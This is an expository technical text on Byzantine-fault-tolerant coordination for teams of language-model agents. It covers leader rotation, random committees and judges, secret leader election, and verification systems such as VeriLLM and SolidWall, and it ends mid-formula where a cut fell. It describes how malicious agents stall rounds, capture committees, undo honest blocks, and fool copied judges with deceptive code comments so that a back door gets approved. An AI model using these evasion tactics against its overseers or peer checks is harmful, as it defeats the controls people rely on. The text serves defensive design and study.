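A penalty works only if the attacker has more to lose than to gain. The shop team could bar an agent from future draws for failing to reveal its number, but that would not deter an attacker who needs to be judged only once. A threshold beacon is safer for that draw because an agent can't change the result by staying silent.

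## Rotating the leader

Random selection sometimes makes a bad agent the leader, and rotation gives every bad agent a turn. The harm a bad leader can do depends on what the leader is allowed to do. In the protocols computer scientists have developed for this problem, the leader only proposes and the rest of the group decides, so a bad leader can waste time but can't force a decision through alone. Builders of language-model groups have begun to copy these protocols.

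### One round

Many of them follow HotStuff, which Yin and colleagues published in 2019. Suppose the shop team drops its single judge and lets all ten agents vote on each merged version of the code. Up to three agents may be bad, the most that a group of ten can tolerate. A round then goes like this:

1. The leader sends everyone a proposed version, which builds on the last one the group approved.
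2. Each agent checks the proposal and sends the leader a signed vote.
3. When the leader has seven votes, it combines them into a quorum certificate, a proof that seven agents approved, and sends it to everyone.
4. Further votes of the same kind confirm the certificate, and the version becomes final.
5. If the leader doesn't produce a certificate before a time limit, the agents give up on it and turn to the next leader.

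*Consensus as Collapse Policy* (2026) explains that the agents carry the newest certificate into the next round, and the new leader continues from it.

Seven votes are enough because any two groups of seven agents out of ten share at least four members. At most three of those four are bad, so at least one is honest, and an honest agent never votes for two conflicting proposals in the same round. A bad leader therefore can't get certificates for both. It also can't get a back door approved unless at least four honest agents miss it. But it can stay silent until time runs out, leave out code from a worker it wants to block, or propose a version that is acceptable but poor.

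All votes go through the leader, so the group forms a star network whose hub changes whenever the leader does. This takes far fewer messages than PBFT, an older protocol by Castro and Liskov in which every agent sends its vote to every other agent.

The time limit is hard to set because a long one lets each silent leader waste more time, while a short one removes honest leaders that are just slow. *Sharpedo* (2026) points out that if messages keep taking longer than the limit, the group keeps changing leaders and never decides anything. This is a risk with language models because some take much longer to answer than others.

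### Choosing the next leader

PBFT keeps its leader until the other nodes find it faulty, then replaces it with the next one on a predefined list. HotStuff changes leaders regularly, even when nothing has gone wrong. *Optimizing View Change for Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Parallel Consensus* (2026) compares both with a newer protocol, PrestigeBFT, which favors leaders that have been reliable.

The simplest order is round-robin, in which agents take turns down a list. *OrbitBFT* (2026), a protocol for satellites, assigns the lead in round v to the node whose number is the remainder when v is divided by the number of nodes. If f nodes are bad, the group reaches an honest leader after at most f bad ones. Three bad agents in the shop team could therefore cause at most three failed rounds in a row.

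Independent random draws have no such limit. If a fraction a of the agents is bad, each draw finds an honest leader with probability 1 − a, so the average number of draws needed is

1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a).

With three bad agents out of ten, this is an average of 1.43 draws. The table compares this average with those for lists that the group starts at a random point.

| How the group of ten picks leaders | Average number tried until one is honest | Chance that the first four are all bad |
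|---|---|---|
| New random draw each time | 1.43 | 0.8% |
| List in random order | 1.38 | 0 |
| List with no two bad agents side by side | 1.30 | 0 |
| List with all three bad agents side by side | 1.60 | 0 |

The averages are close, and under every rule the bad agents hold 30% of the turns in the long run. If the only threat is a few insiders that stall, a list in random order is slightly better than fresh draws on average and much better in the worst case. Fresh draws are better against an outside attacker, who can read a public list in advance.

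### Leaders with a record

Under both methods, an agent that stalled every time it led will lead again just as often, because its record doesn't affect its turns. *Reputation-Based Leader Election under Partial Synchrony* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a scoring system to HotStuff that makes turns depend on past behavior. A node needs at least one point to lead. It loses one point when its turn starts and gets it back if the group accepts its proposal. If it lets the time run out, it loses a further n points, where n is the size of the group, although no score can fall below zero. While a node has no points, the next eligible node on the list takes its turns. Excluded nodes can slowly earn points back by voting promptly for other leaders' proposals, and every node is given a point from time to time, so an honest node that had network trouble isn't excluded for good.

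The researchers tested this on 16 servers in northern China, one of which was bad. It voted promptly to build up its score and then stalled whenever it led. Under round-robin it led just over 6% of rounds, its one-in-16 share, and the group completed about 1,260 operations a second, compared with about 38,000 when nothing went wrong. Throughput fell this far because the group waited 1.5 seconds for a stalled leader, while an operation normally took about 37 milliseconds. With the scoring system, the bad server led fewer than 2% of rounds and the group averaged about 5,300 operations a second. With three bad servers, scoring raised the average from about 330 operations a second to 1,100.

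The details of the scoring matter a great deal. ABSE, an earlier reputation system, did no better than round-robin against these attackers, because they could earn a good score by voting. But when three servers simply crashed, ABSE was the best of the three methods, with 11,300 operations a second against 4,500 for the new system.

Reputation has two weaknesses as a defense for central positions. First, it can give attackers advance notice of who will lead. Liu and colleagues fix each leader at least 17 rounds ahead in a group of 16 so that all nodes agree on it. That is less than a second when rounds go smoothly, but in a group of language models that needs four minutes per round, an outside attacker would have over an hour's notice. Second, a score reflects past behavior. An insider that needs only one turn to plant a back door can behave perfectly until then, and if the others don't notice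 the back door, the insider keeps its score afterward.

### When the next leader can undo the last one's work

Many blockchains save messages by using chained versions of these protocols, in which the group votes once per round and each vote also helps confirm earlier blocks. A block therefore becomes final only after later leaders build on it, and those leaders may be bad. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leader Rotation Is Not Enough*, calculated how much a bad leader can gain from this.

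In chained HotStuff, suppose honest leaders produced blocks 12 and 13, and a bad agent leads round 14. The bad agent can ignore both blocks and attach its own to block 11, which the voting rules allow. The next honest leader builds on the block with the newest certificate, which is now block 14, so blocks 12 and 13 drop out of the chain. The bad leader is hard to punish because an honest leader that had missed some messages might have done the same.

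An honest block thus survives only if the next two leaders are also honest. If the group draws leaders at random and a fraction a is bad, the chance of this is (1 − a)². Bad leaders' own blocks always survive, so the honest share of final blocks is

(1 − a)³ / ((1 − a)³ + a).

When three of ten agents are bad, 51% of honest blocks disappear, and the bad agents write 47% of the final chain while taking 30% of the turns. The formula gives the same values that Niu and colleagues found by searching for the attacker's best strategy. Their predictions also closely matched experiments with up to 18 bad nodes out of 60.

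The table gives the honest nodes' share of final blocks. Two-chain HotStuff is a variant in which a bad leader can override only one block.

| Bad nodes | Fair share | Two-chain HotStuff | Chained HotStuff | Chained HotStuff with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 76.2% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| 30% | 70% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 69.2% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 57.1% | 47.1% | 64.0% |

The last column shows a remedy in which an honest leader that sees two competing branches of equal length picks one at random instead of taking the one with the newest certificate. Under the original rules, even a single bad node gains from the attack because it never loses its own block. With random choice it can lose that block, and the attack increases the bad nodes' share only when they make up more than 28.5% of the group. The remedy helps less against an attacker who only wants to suppress other nodes'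 blocks and is willing to lose some of its own. With a third of the nodes bad, honest leaders still lose 31% of their blocks, down from 56% under the original rules.

Niu and colleagues found a complete remedy for another protocol, Fast-HotStuff. Normally the next leader collects the votes on the current block, so a dishonest one can hide them and pretend the block failed. If the current leader instead collects the votes and sends everyone the resulting certificate before it steps down, the next leader can't discard the block. This takes one extra message step per round. A team of agents could do the same by having each coordinator get its work approved and send everyone the proof before the next coordinator starts.

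A fixed order makes chained protocols more vulnerable because an attacker can choose which places on the list to corrupt. Niu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker stops chained HotStuff completely under round-robin but only slows it under random draws. A block becomes final only if three leaders in a row do their job and a fourth collects the last votes. If the bad agents in a group of ten hold places 3, 6 and 10 on the list, there are never four honest leaders in a row, so those agents can prevent any block from becoming final. With random draws, the next four leaders are all honest 24% of the time, so the group keeps making progress.

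### Language models as leaders

These guarantees assume that honest members follow the rules exactly, which language models don't always do. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that agents instructed by prompts can fail to agree even when there are few enough bad agents for a classical protocol to succeed. The agents reached agreement when ordinary code filtered the values they exchanged. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) notes that an agent may change its mind after reading the others' reasoning, so a majority in one round can disappear in the next. A majority can also share the same mistake. It is therefore better for ordinary code to handle votes, certificates and time limits, and for the models to judge only the content.

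*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a network along these lines, called Trusted MultiLLMN. The leader writes an answer to a user's question and sends both to the other models. Each writes its own answer and votes yes to the leader's unless it rates its own higher. If the yes votes carry more than two-thirds of the total voting weight, the leader sends out a proof of this, the others confirm it, and the answer goes into a blockchain.

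Each model's vote is weighted by the quality of its answers and by how trustworthy it is. To set the initial quality weights, 15 volunteers scored ten models, and Qwen 2.5 received almost eight times the weight of SparkDesk V4.0. After that, the leader of each round may adjust the other models' weights based on how they did in the previous round. This gives the leader a lot of power, and a bad model in that position could shift weight to its accomplices.

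The model that receives a user's request leads the vote on it; no schedule or random draw is involved. Leadership therefore changes only when requests go to different models, and an attacker who corrupts a model that receives many requests would often control the leader.

Luo and colleagues found in simulations that their method reached agreement more often than three other protocols. But they counted a round as a success when the leader's answer got enough weight, even if it was wrong. They also drew the models' trust scores from a probability distribution instead of attacking real models. Fifteen volunteers preferred the network's answers to those of single models.

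Agents vote yes unless they have a better answer, which can cause delay even when no agent is malicious. Suppose ten honest agents have equal weights and agree on the ranking of their answers. The leader gets its own vote and the votes of all agents with worse answers. To reach seven votes, its answer must be among the four best, so a randomly drawn leader fails 60% of the time, and the group needs 2.5 attempts on average.

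### Deciding without a leader

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, make two criticisms of leader-based groups like this one. First, if several bad leaders are chosen in a row, each forces another round of slow model calls. Second, because the group votes on one proposal at a time, it can accept a mediocre answer when a better one exists. For example, if seven agents decide by majority, the fourth-best answer can win with the votes of its author and the three agents that did worse.

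Jo and Park's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Worker agents answer the question at the same time, and a separate group of evaluators scores every answer on five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic. The system combines the evaluators' scores for each answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and picks the answer with the highest combined score. With only one criterion, this would be the ordinary median, so if three honest evaluators gave an answer 80, 82 and 85 and two bad ones gave it 0, the average would fall to 49 but the median would be 80.

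On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park estimated that a group with a leader would get 64 right if it required two-thirds of the votes and 50 if it required a simple majority. These estimates assume that the leader always proposes the worst answer that could still win, which with nine workers is the fourth-best or fifth-best, depending on the vote required. A randomly drawn leader would often have a better answer, so DecentLLMs' real advantage is probably smaller. The estimates also suggest a tradeoff, since a stricter vote keeps out more poor answers but makes more rounds fail.

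DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, however many bad agents there were. In Jo and Park's simulation of leader-based groups, the time rose almost in proportion to the number of bad agents, because they assumed that the bad agents all led one after another, which is again the worst case. If a failed round also took 221 seconds, a group of ten with three bad agents would be delayed by 11 minutes in the worst case, but by about a minute and a half on average if leaders were drawn at random.

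Jo and Park tested the system's resistance to bad evaluators on a single question. To eight honest evaluators, they added bad ones that gave full marks to a bad worker's answer and zero to all others. The system still chose a correct answer with six bad evaluators but chose the bad worker's answer with seven. The bad answer was easy to spot because Jo and Park simulated bad workers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. Even so, the evaluators ranked one honest worker's wrong answer above two correct ones. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* adds that the method becomes fragile when evaluators' scores vary widely, and that it needs a link between every evaluator and every worker.

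Removing the leader also leaves the evaluators in a central position, because they now decide the outcome. An attacker who controls enough of them can choose the answer, but has to corrupt seven out of 15 instead of one leader. Leaderless decisions suit tasks where agents can produce complete answers independently and then compare them, but are harder to apply to a job like the shop's payment system, where someone first has to divide the work.

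### Hiding the next leader

A group that uses a leader can hide who will lead next. The verifiable random functions described in the previous section let each agent learn privately whether it has won, but a round can have several winners or none. Secret leader election picks exactly one winner per round. Ethereum's proposal EIP-7441 would do this with a method called Whisk, adapted from the work of Boneh and colleagues (*Whisk*).

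Whisk works like shuffling sealed envelopes that only their owners can recognize. Each validator has a secret number k and publishes a pair of values called a tracker,

(rG, krG),

where G is a public point on an elliptic curve and r is a random number. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backward to find the number is not feasible. Anyone can multiply both parts by another random number z to get (zrG, zkrG). The new pair looks unrelated to the old one, but its second part is still k times its first, so the owner can recognize it. The election has four steps:

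1. A public draw, based on Ethereum's RANDAO, picks 16,384 candidates. Everyone can see who they are.
2. For the next 8,192 slots, or about 27 hours, each block's proposer takes a small batch of trackers, shuffles them and multiplies each by a new random number. It also proves that it didn't replace any of them.
3. A second public draw assigns 8,192 of the shuffled trackers to the following 8,192 slots.
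4. When a slot arrives, the owner of its tracker publishes a block with a proof that it knows k.

Nobody else knows who the proposer is until the block appears. One honest shuffle hides a tracker's place in the earlier list only among the trackers in the same batch, so many proposers shuffle in turn.

Ethereum labels its specification of Whisk a work in progress, and researchers are still finding attacks on similar methods. Dou, Ni and colleagues (2025) describe one in which a bad leader publishes several versions of the election's state that all pass the checks. Later elections may then no longer produce exactly one leader.

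### Simulated attacks on a hidden leader

*Secret Leader Election in Ethereum PoS* (Burianová, Perešíni and Homoliak, 2025) simulates attacks on a simplified version of Ethereum. It compares the current public schedule with Whisk and with homomorphic sortition, in which validators compute the draw on encrypted data and then jointly decrypt a token that only the winner can claim.

The attacker tried to knock proposers offline by flooding them with traffic. It could match 80% of validators to their network addresses, and 20% of validators had their own defenses. Each simulation lasted six epochs, or 192 slots, with 1,000 validators for Whisk and 100 for homomorphic sortition. A targeted attack flooded the proposer of each slot, while a broad attack flooded a tenth of the validators without knowing who would propose next.

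| Method | Blocks missed in a targeted attack | Blocks missed in a broad attack |
|---|---|---|
| Public schedule | 64% | 6–8% |
| Whisk | Almost none | 28% |
| Homomorphic sortition | Almost none | 6–8% |

The 64% is the product of two assumptions, an 80% chance that the attacker has the right address and an 80% chance that the target has no defenses of its own. The result for Whisk in a broad attack arises because Whisk hides which candidate will propose a given block, but the list of candidates is public, so the attacker can concentrate its traffic on them. On the real network, which has around a million validators, an attacker able to flood 16,384 of them would hit 1.6% of proposers in a blind attack, but could hit every candidate under Whisk.

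The figures come from a single illustrative run. The researchers repeated the simulations five times for the public schedule and for Whisk, but ran homomorphic sortition only once because it was slow. They also left out network delays, so the results compare the methods under the same assumptions but don't predict how many blocks Ethereum would lose.

Burianová and colleagues also simulated censorship, in which the attacker tries to silence only a chosen group of validators. Under the public schedule, the attacker blocked 69% to 71% of its victims, but the network as a whole missed only 6% to 7% of its slots, which could pass for ordinary faults. A team of agents that monitors only its overall rate of failed rounds could miss a similar attack. Both secret methods stopped an attacker that struck only when a victim was about to propose, but neither helped when the attacker flooded its victims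 all the time, because it didn't need to know when their turns came.

With 1,000 validators, processing a block took 13 milliseconds on average under the public schedule, 265 milliseconds under Whisk and almost 34 minutes under homomorphic sortition. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, so only homomorphic sortition is too slow.

Groups of language models have far fewer members and much slower rounds. A quarter of a second is negligible next to the 221 seconds DecentLLMs needed for a decision. Homomorphic sortition took 277 seconds even with ten validators, which would more than double such a round. Whisk's public list of candidates would do no extra harm in a team of ten, where everyone is a candidate anyway. But hiding the leader of a small team gives little protection against blind attacks, and it doesn't reduce how often an insider leads.

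## Drawing committees and judges at random

A group can limit what a single bad agent can do by giving the decision to a committee. Drawing the members at random prevents an attacker from corrupting them in advance. A majority vote is then safe as long as most members are honest. The draw can still give bad agents the majority by chance, which is called committee capture, but the probability of this is easy to calculate.

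### The chance of a corrupt majority

Suppose a pool of n agents contains f bad ones, and the group draws a committee of k members, where k is odd. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n, the chance of capture is

P = Σ C(f, t) · C(n − f, k − t) / C(n, k),

where t is the number of bad members and the sum runs from (k + 1)/2 to k. This is the upper tail of the hypergeometric distribution. For example, if three of the ten agents in the shop team are bad and the team draws three judges from all ten, there are 120 possible committees. Of these, 21 have two bad members and one has three, so the chance of capture is 22/120, or 18.3%.

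In a large pool, filling one seat hardly changes who is left for the next. Each seat then goes to a bad agent with about the same probability a = f/n, and the binomial formula is a good approximation:

P ≈ Σ C(k, t) · aᵗ · (1 − a)ᵏ⁻ᵗ.

The approximation overstates the risk in small pools. For the shop team's three judges, it gives 21.6% instead of 18.3% because it ignores that each bad agent drawn leaves one fewer in the pool. The table shows the approximation for large pools.

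| Share of bad agents | 1 member | 3 members | 7 members | 21 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 0.0001% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 17.4% |

Larger committees greatly reduce the risk of capture when bad agents are rare, but help much less when bad agents are close to half the pool. When bad agents are more than half, larger committees increase the risk.

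A 3.3% risk per decision adds up. If the group draws a new committee of seven for every decision, the chance of at least one capture in 21 decisions is 1 − 0.967²¹, or about even odds. With committees of 21, it would take more than 700 decisions to reach even odds. Keeping the same committee stops the risk from adding up but gives an outside attacker plenty of time to corrupt it, as with a permanent leader.

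If bad agents are a minority of the pool, a vote of the whole pool removes the risk of a corrupt majority. Committees mainly save work, since running 21 judges takes much less computation than running 1,000. In a team of ten the saving is small, and it may be simpler to let every agent vote on important decisions.

The table applies to committees whose members each vote once. If the committee instead runs a Byzantine agreement protocol, bad agents need only about a third of the seats to break it. With 20% bad agents in the pool, a committee of 21 has seven or more bad members 11% of the time, so systems that run these protocols use much larger committees.

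### Algorand

Chen and Micali (2016), in *ALGORAND*, describe a blockchain that relies on random committees even though its attacker can corrupt any user instantly, at any time. The attacker can also coordinate all the users it has corrupted and delay messages within limits. The main restriction is that honest users must hold two-thirds of the money in the system. Algorand adds a block in these steps:

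1. The previous round fixes a public random seed.
2. Each user applies a verifiable random function to the seed with their own secret key and learns privately whether they have won a role.
3. A user who wins the role of leader prepares a block in private, then sends it out with a credential that proves the win.
4. Other winners, called verifiers, each send one message about the proposed block, also with a credential.
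5. A newly drawn set of verifiers carries out the next step, and this continues until they agree on a block and enough of them have signed it.

By the time the attacker learns who the leader is, the leader has finished its job and the block is spreading through the network. The draw can produce more than one leader, so the verifiers also have to agree on which block to accept.

A user's chance of winning a role is proportional to the money they hold, so joining under many names gains them nothing. Somebody with 2% of the money gets about 2% of the roles, whether they keep it in one account or spread it over a thousand. Chen and Micali also allow a version with a fixed membership, in which two-thirds of the users must be honest and money doesn't matter. A team of agents is closer to this version, so it still needs control over who may register.

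If the seed were derived directly from the last block, an attacker could steer the draw by varying its own payments. Chen and Micali warn that an attacker with a thousandth of the money could make every leader malicious this way. Algorand therefore maintains the seed as a separate quantity, and they prove that the attacker can't usefully influence it.

Verifiers are harder to protect than leaders because agreement takes several steps. The protocol runs in loops of three steps, and each loop has a better than one-in-three chance of ending in agreement, so it needs fewer than three loops on average. If the same verifiers served throughout, the attacker could see their names in the first step and corrupt them all before the second. Drawing new verifiers for every step prevents this. The protocol allows it because it has a property Chen and Micali call player replaceability, which means that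 it still works when a completely new set of users carries out each step. The new verifiers need only the public messages from earlier steps, so the attacker gains almost nothing by corrupting verifiers who have already sent their messages.

An attacker who corrupts a verifier after it votes could still use the key that proved its right to vote to send a second, contradictory vote for the same step. According to *A Lower Bound for Byzantine Agreement and Consensus for Adaptive Adversaries*, Algorand prevents this by having honest users erase a one-time key before they send their message. Secure erasure is hard to guarantee in real software. Another remedy is to make the lottery depend on the content of the vote, so an agent that wins the right to vote yes has probably not won the right to vote no. This works for a yes-or-no verdict, but when there are many possible proposals, an attacker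 can keep inventing new ones until its own agents win the right to vote for one of them. The paper's own solution is to make each vote require a slow calculation, so a second vote would come too late.

Algorand's protection also depends on its large scale. The design calls on about 1,500 users per block, from a population that could number in the millions. If 20% of that population is bad, the chance that they fill a third of a 1,500-member committee is far below one in a trillion. At 30% the chance is about 0.3%, so even a committee this large is safe only if the share of bad users stays well under a third. In a team of ten, successive committees would often overlap. If an attacker corrupts all three judges right after they vote, the attacker has an 18% chance of controlling a majority of the next three-member committee, as in the earlier example with three insiders.

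A judge that reads a finished piece of code is easier to replace than a coordinator, which would have to publicly record everything it had learned about the workers before a new agent could take over.

### When an attacker can take a message back

Algorand assumes that nobody can remove a message once an honest user has sent it. Abraham, Chan and colleagues (2018) proved in *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* that small-committee protocols need this assumption. Their strongly adaptive attacker sees an agent's message, corrupts that agent in the same round, and removes the message before anyone receives it. Someone who controls the routers carrying the agents' outgoing messages could do this.

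The theorem concerns Byzantine broadcast, in which one known sender has a value and all honest agents must end with the same value, which has to be the sender's if the sender is honest. Suppose a protocol achieves this with probability at least 3/4 + ε against a strongly adaptive attacker that can corrupt up to f agents. Then the honest agents must send, on average, at least

(εf)² messages.

If the attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the group, doubling the group's size quadruples this minimum number of messages. The number sent in a small-committee protocol grows much more slowly, so beyond some size no such protocol can be secure. The same limit applies to Byzantine agreement without a special sender, because a group can turn an agreement protocol into a broadcast protocol by having the sender first message everyone.

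The theorem holds even when messages arrive on time, every agent knows every other agent's public key, and the protocol can use randomness and strong cryptographic tools. The attacker can succeed by blocking messages, without lying, but it must be able to remove a message after seeing it.

The proof builds on an older argument by Dolev and Reischuk for protocols without randomness. Suppose the sender is honest and sends 0. The attacker controls f/2 agents that ignore the first f/2 messages they receive and send nothing to each other, but otherwise behave normally. If the group sends these agents too few messages in total, at least one of them, say agent 7, receives no more than f/2. Now suppose that agent 7 is honest, and the attacker instead corrupts the agents that would have written to it and blocks those messages. The other honest agents notice no difference and settle on 0. Agent 7 receives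 nothing and has to guess. If it would guess 1, the group disagrees, and if it would guess 0, the attacker can run the same attack when the sender's value is 1.

A strongly adaptive attacker can easily cut off an agent that hears only from a small committee, even if the committee is drawn at random. The attacker can't tell in advance who will write to agent 7, but it can wait for each message, corrupt the sender and delete the message.

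The formula does not constrain small teams. With f = 3 and a protocol that never fails, ε is 1/4 and the formula requires less than one message. But the attack still works on a small team that relies on a committee. If the attacker controls the shop team's message router and can corrupt three agents, it can wait for three secretly drawn judges to send their verdicts, then corrupt those judges, delete their verdicts and send its own. A vote of all ten agents under a standard Byzantine agreement protocol would survive, because the protocol can tolerate three bad agents out of ten.

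An attacker that can't remove messages is much weaker. For this case, Abraham and colleagues give a protocol in which only a small part of the group speaks. It tolerates almost half the agents being corrupt if messages arrive on time. The protocol ties the right to speak to the content of the vote and doesn't rely on erasing keys, but it does need agents to register public keys beforehand. The same paper proves that, without such setup, a protocol in which agents send at most C messages to the whole group can't reliably tolerate C corruptions.

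*Validated Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience* (2018) points out that if a network has no time limits, an attacker who can delay messages indefinitely can effectively remove one by holding it back, corrupting its sender and never delivering it. Almost the same lower bound then applies. Language-model agents often take very different amounts of time to answer, and a team that waits indefinitely for late verdicts is open to this attack. A firm deadline prevents it only if the attacker can't delay messages past the deadline.

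Randomness and secrecy both matter for these savings. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) proves that without randomness, the number of messages must grow with the square of f for every nontrivial kind of agreement, even on a reliable network. *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary* (Efron, 2026) considers a strongly adaptive attacker that can also see every agent's full internal state, so no agent can keep its lot secret. If that attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the group, the number of rounds must grow almost in proportion to the group's size.

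### Random checks on language models

Several recent systems use randomly drawn committees to check language models' work or to settle disputes. Some of their claims come from experiments and others only from mathematical arguments.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which people rent out their computers to run language models. A dishonest provider could save money by secretly running a smaller or compressed model. For each job, a scheduler uses a verifiable random function to choose one computer to run it and several others to verify the result. The verifiers run the finished text through the same model in a single pass, which takes about 1% as much computation as generating it, and compare the model's internal values with those the provider reported. They commit to their results before revealing them, so they can't copy each other.

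On a network of ten computers, this caught at least 99.8% of attempts to use a compressed model, stop early, pass off another model's text or skip verification. With the chosen settings, it also rejected 1.9% of honest work. When Wang and colleagues removed the random selection, collusion succeeded 6.4 times as often. This is rare experimental evidence for random selection itself, but they report only the ratio, so the success rate could have risen from 1% to 6.4% or from 10% to 64%.

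VeriLLM deals with captured committees by letting a rejected provider appeal once to a larger one. In the paper's example, a provider that accepts rejection loses 2 units, one that appeals and wins gains 6, and one that appeals and loses is down 10. If p is the chance of winning, an appeal is worthwhile when

6p − 10(1 − p) > −2,

which means when p is above one half. If most verifiers are honest, an honest provider should expect to win and a dishonest one to lose. The second committee is large enough if its size exceeds

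ln(1/ξ) / (2(h − ½)²),

where ξ is the acceptable chance of a wrong result and h is the chance that a verifier drawn at random is honest and gets the right result. For a 0.1% chance of error, this requires 39 verifiers when h is 80% and about 345 when h is 60%. The formula is cautious, since 21 members already suffice in the first case according to the table above.

Wang and colleagues prove that these incentives work but do not test the appeals. Their example also covers only wrongful rejection. If a captured committee approves bad work, the provider has no reason to appeal. Elsewhere in the paper, any verifier can demand a second round, which would help if at least one honest verifier did so. For the shop team, wrongful approval is the more serious error because it allows a back door to be released. Any judge in the minority should therefore be able to trigger a larger vote.

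VeriLLM also lets one honest verifier submit a mathematical proof that the work is wrong. In principle, a committee with this option fails only if every member is bad. If 20% of verifiers are bad, a random committee of seven has a bad majority about once in 30 draws, but is entirely bad only about once in 78,000. Such a proof is possible because whether a given model produced a given text is a precise question. Nobody can prove in this way that an essay is poor or a plan unwise. VeriLLM doesn't check whether the answer is good either, so an honest computer that runs the right model on a malicious prompt would pass.

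*SolidWall*, an anonymous manuscript, describes random auditors that do check content. Before an agent's output goes to the others, a randomly drawn committee of agents votes on whether it is valid, and ordinary code in each agent counts the votes. In the main experiment, eight agents, one of them malicious, answered questions from three benchmarks. Four auditors checked each output, and three had to approve it. When the agents formed a chain and the malicious one spread misinformation, accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 90.7% to 66.3% without the defense and was 87.7% with it. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.7% without the defense and was 72.7% with it, so the defense recovered about three-quarters of the loss.

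These results show that auditing helps, but not that random selection does. The single malicious agent could never capture the committee, because it couldn't supply three approvals. The experiment also didn't include a fixed committee of auditors for comparison. Another test used up to 50 agents, 30% of them malicious. In a fully connected group of ten, accuracy fell from 88.6% with no malicious agents to 78.6% with three. If the committee still had four members and needed three votes, malicious auditors could have approved an output by themselves only one time in 30, so capture probably explains little of that drop. More likely, honest auditors approved wrong answers, or malicious agents contributed too little of value.

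The auditors reduced overhead compared with a system in which all agents debate and vote. With six agents and no attack, SolidWall added 35% to the running time and the other system added 68%.

*Accord* (Schuh, 2026) proposes random juries for disputes on the blockchain Solana, such as whether a freelancer finished a job. Jurors put down a deposit, and a larger deposit raises their chance of selection, but each selected juror has one vote. Jurors who vote against the final ruling lose part of their deposit. The first jury has 3 members, and successive appeals enlarge it to 7, 15 and 31. An attacker with 40% of all deposits would control a jury of 3 about 35% of the time and a jury of 31 about 13% of the time. With 60% of the deposits, the figures are 65% and 87%, so appeals then favor the attacker.

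One person can get around the rule that a juror can hold only one seat by registering several times and dividing the deposit among the registrations. Accord can require a credential from an outside organization for each registration, but that organization then has to prevent duplicates. Jurors can also prove to a briber how they voted by revealing the secret number they used to commit to their vote. Athens avoided this with ballots that looked alike from outside. If the losing side appeals every time, a briber has to buy 30 votes over four rounds, but it might be cheaper to pay the losing side not to appeal.

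Schuh supports these points with calculations and a simulation of the draw, not a test with real jurors. In 200,000 simulated draws of three jurors from a pool of 100, individual jurors' chances differed from those given by the simple formula by up to 14%, because a juror who already has a seat can't win another. Weighting the draw by something scarce could be useful for agents, since copies of an agent cost almost nothing, but Accord doesn't discuss agents as jurors.

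### One random judge or several

Drawing several judges at random for each decision protects against both kinds of attacker better than drawing one judge or keeping a fixed panel, though it takes more work than drawing one. Suppose an attacker can corrupt two of ten possible judges but can't learn the result of the draw in time. If the team draws one judge, the attacker controls the verdict 20% of the time. If it draws three and takes a majority vote, the attacker controls 8/120 of verdicts, or 6.7%, and if it draws five, the attacker never has a majority. If the team keeps a permanent panel of three whose members are known, the attacker controls every verdict.

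If judges give scores instead of votes, a single extreme score can move the average by any amount, as Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) show in *ROPOLL*. They use the geometric median instead, as does the leaderless system DecentLLMs.

Acharya and colleagues tested this with 13 language models as judges on three sets of answers that people or GPT-4 had already scored. They deliberately corrupted some of the judges' scores. In one test, a judge had a 30% chance of having its scores for an answer replaced, with each quality set at random to the lowest or highest possible score. On a scale from 0 to 4, the typical error was 1.55 points for a single large judge, about 1.45 for a panel of three small judges whose scores were averaged, and 1.18 for the same panel using the geometric median. The single judge was almost 18 times as large as the whole panel.

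In another test, the researchers varied the size of the panel, using many combinations of judges. The results for panels of one approximate those of drawing one judge at random. The error fell sharply from one judge to three and hardly at all with a fourth. When nobody corrupted the scores, the geometric median was at most 6.4% less accurate than the average, and the gap was usually under 1%.

When the corrupted scores could be far outside the scale, averaging produced errors of nearly 5,000 points, compared with about nine for the geometric median. This is the most dramatic result, but it matters less in practice because ordinary code could reject such scores. The corruption was also random and independent for each judge. A real attacker would try to corrupt two of the three judges on the same answer, and no way of combining three scores can reliably withstand that. Drawing judges at random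 makes it harder to find the right two, and the geometric median limits the damage if the attacker gets only one, so a team benefits from using both.

### Copies that fail together

All these calculations assume that judges make mistakes independently. This is often false for language models, especially if the judges are copies of one model. A cleverly worded comment in the payment code may convince the model that a back door is a harmless test function. If it convinces one copy, it will probably convince the others, because they read the same comment with the same weights. The attacker then doesn't need to know which copies are judging.

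A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an attack has a probability s of fooling every copy at once, and otherwise the committee faces the usual risk P from separately corrupted members. The total risk is

s + (1 − s)P.

If s is 5% and a fifth of the pool is bad, the risk is 24% for one judge, 8.2% for seven and 5.1% for 21. Even a committee of a million copies could not bring the risk below 5%, and drawing different copies each time doesn't help, since the same attack works on all of them.

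Copies don't always give the same answer, because models choose their words partly at random and agents may have different instructions and memories. SolidWall tested auditors on false arguments written in an authoritative style, and individual auditors rated many of them as probably valid. Committees still caught more of them as their size increased from one auditor to 13. This suggests that the auditors' mistakes were partly independent, at least on the 50 questions in the test. An attacker who could keep rewriting an argument until it fooled every copy would remove much of that benefit.

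Acharya and colleagues measured how closely different models agree. If the errors of N judges have an average correlation γ, averaging them reduces random error only as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

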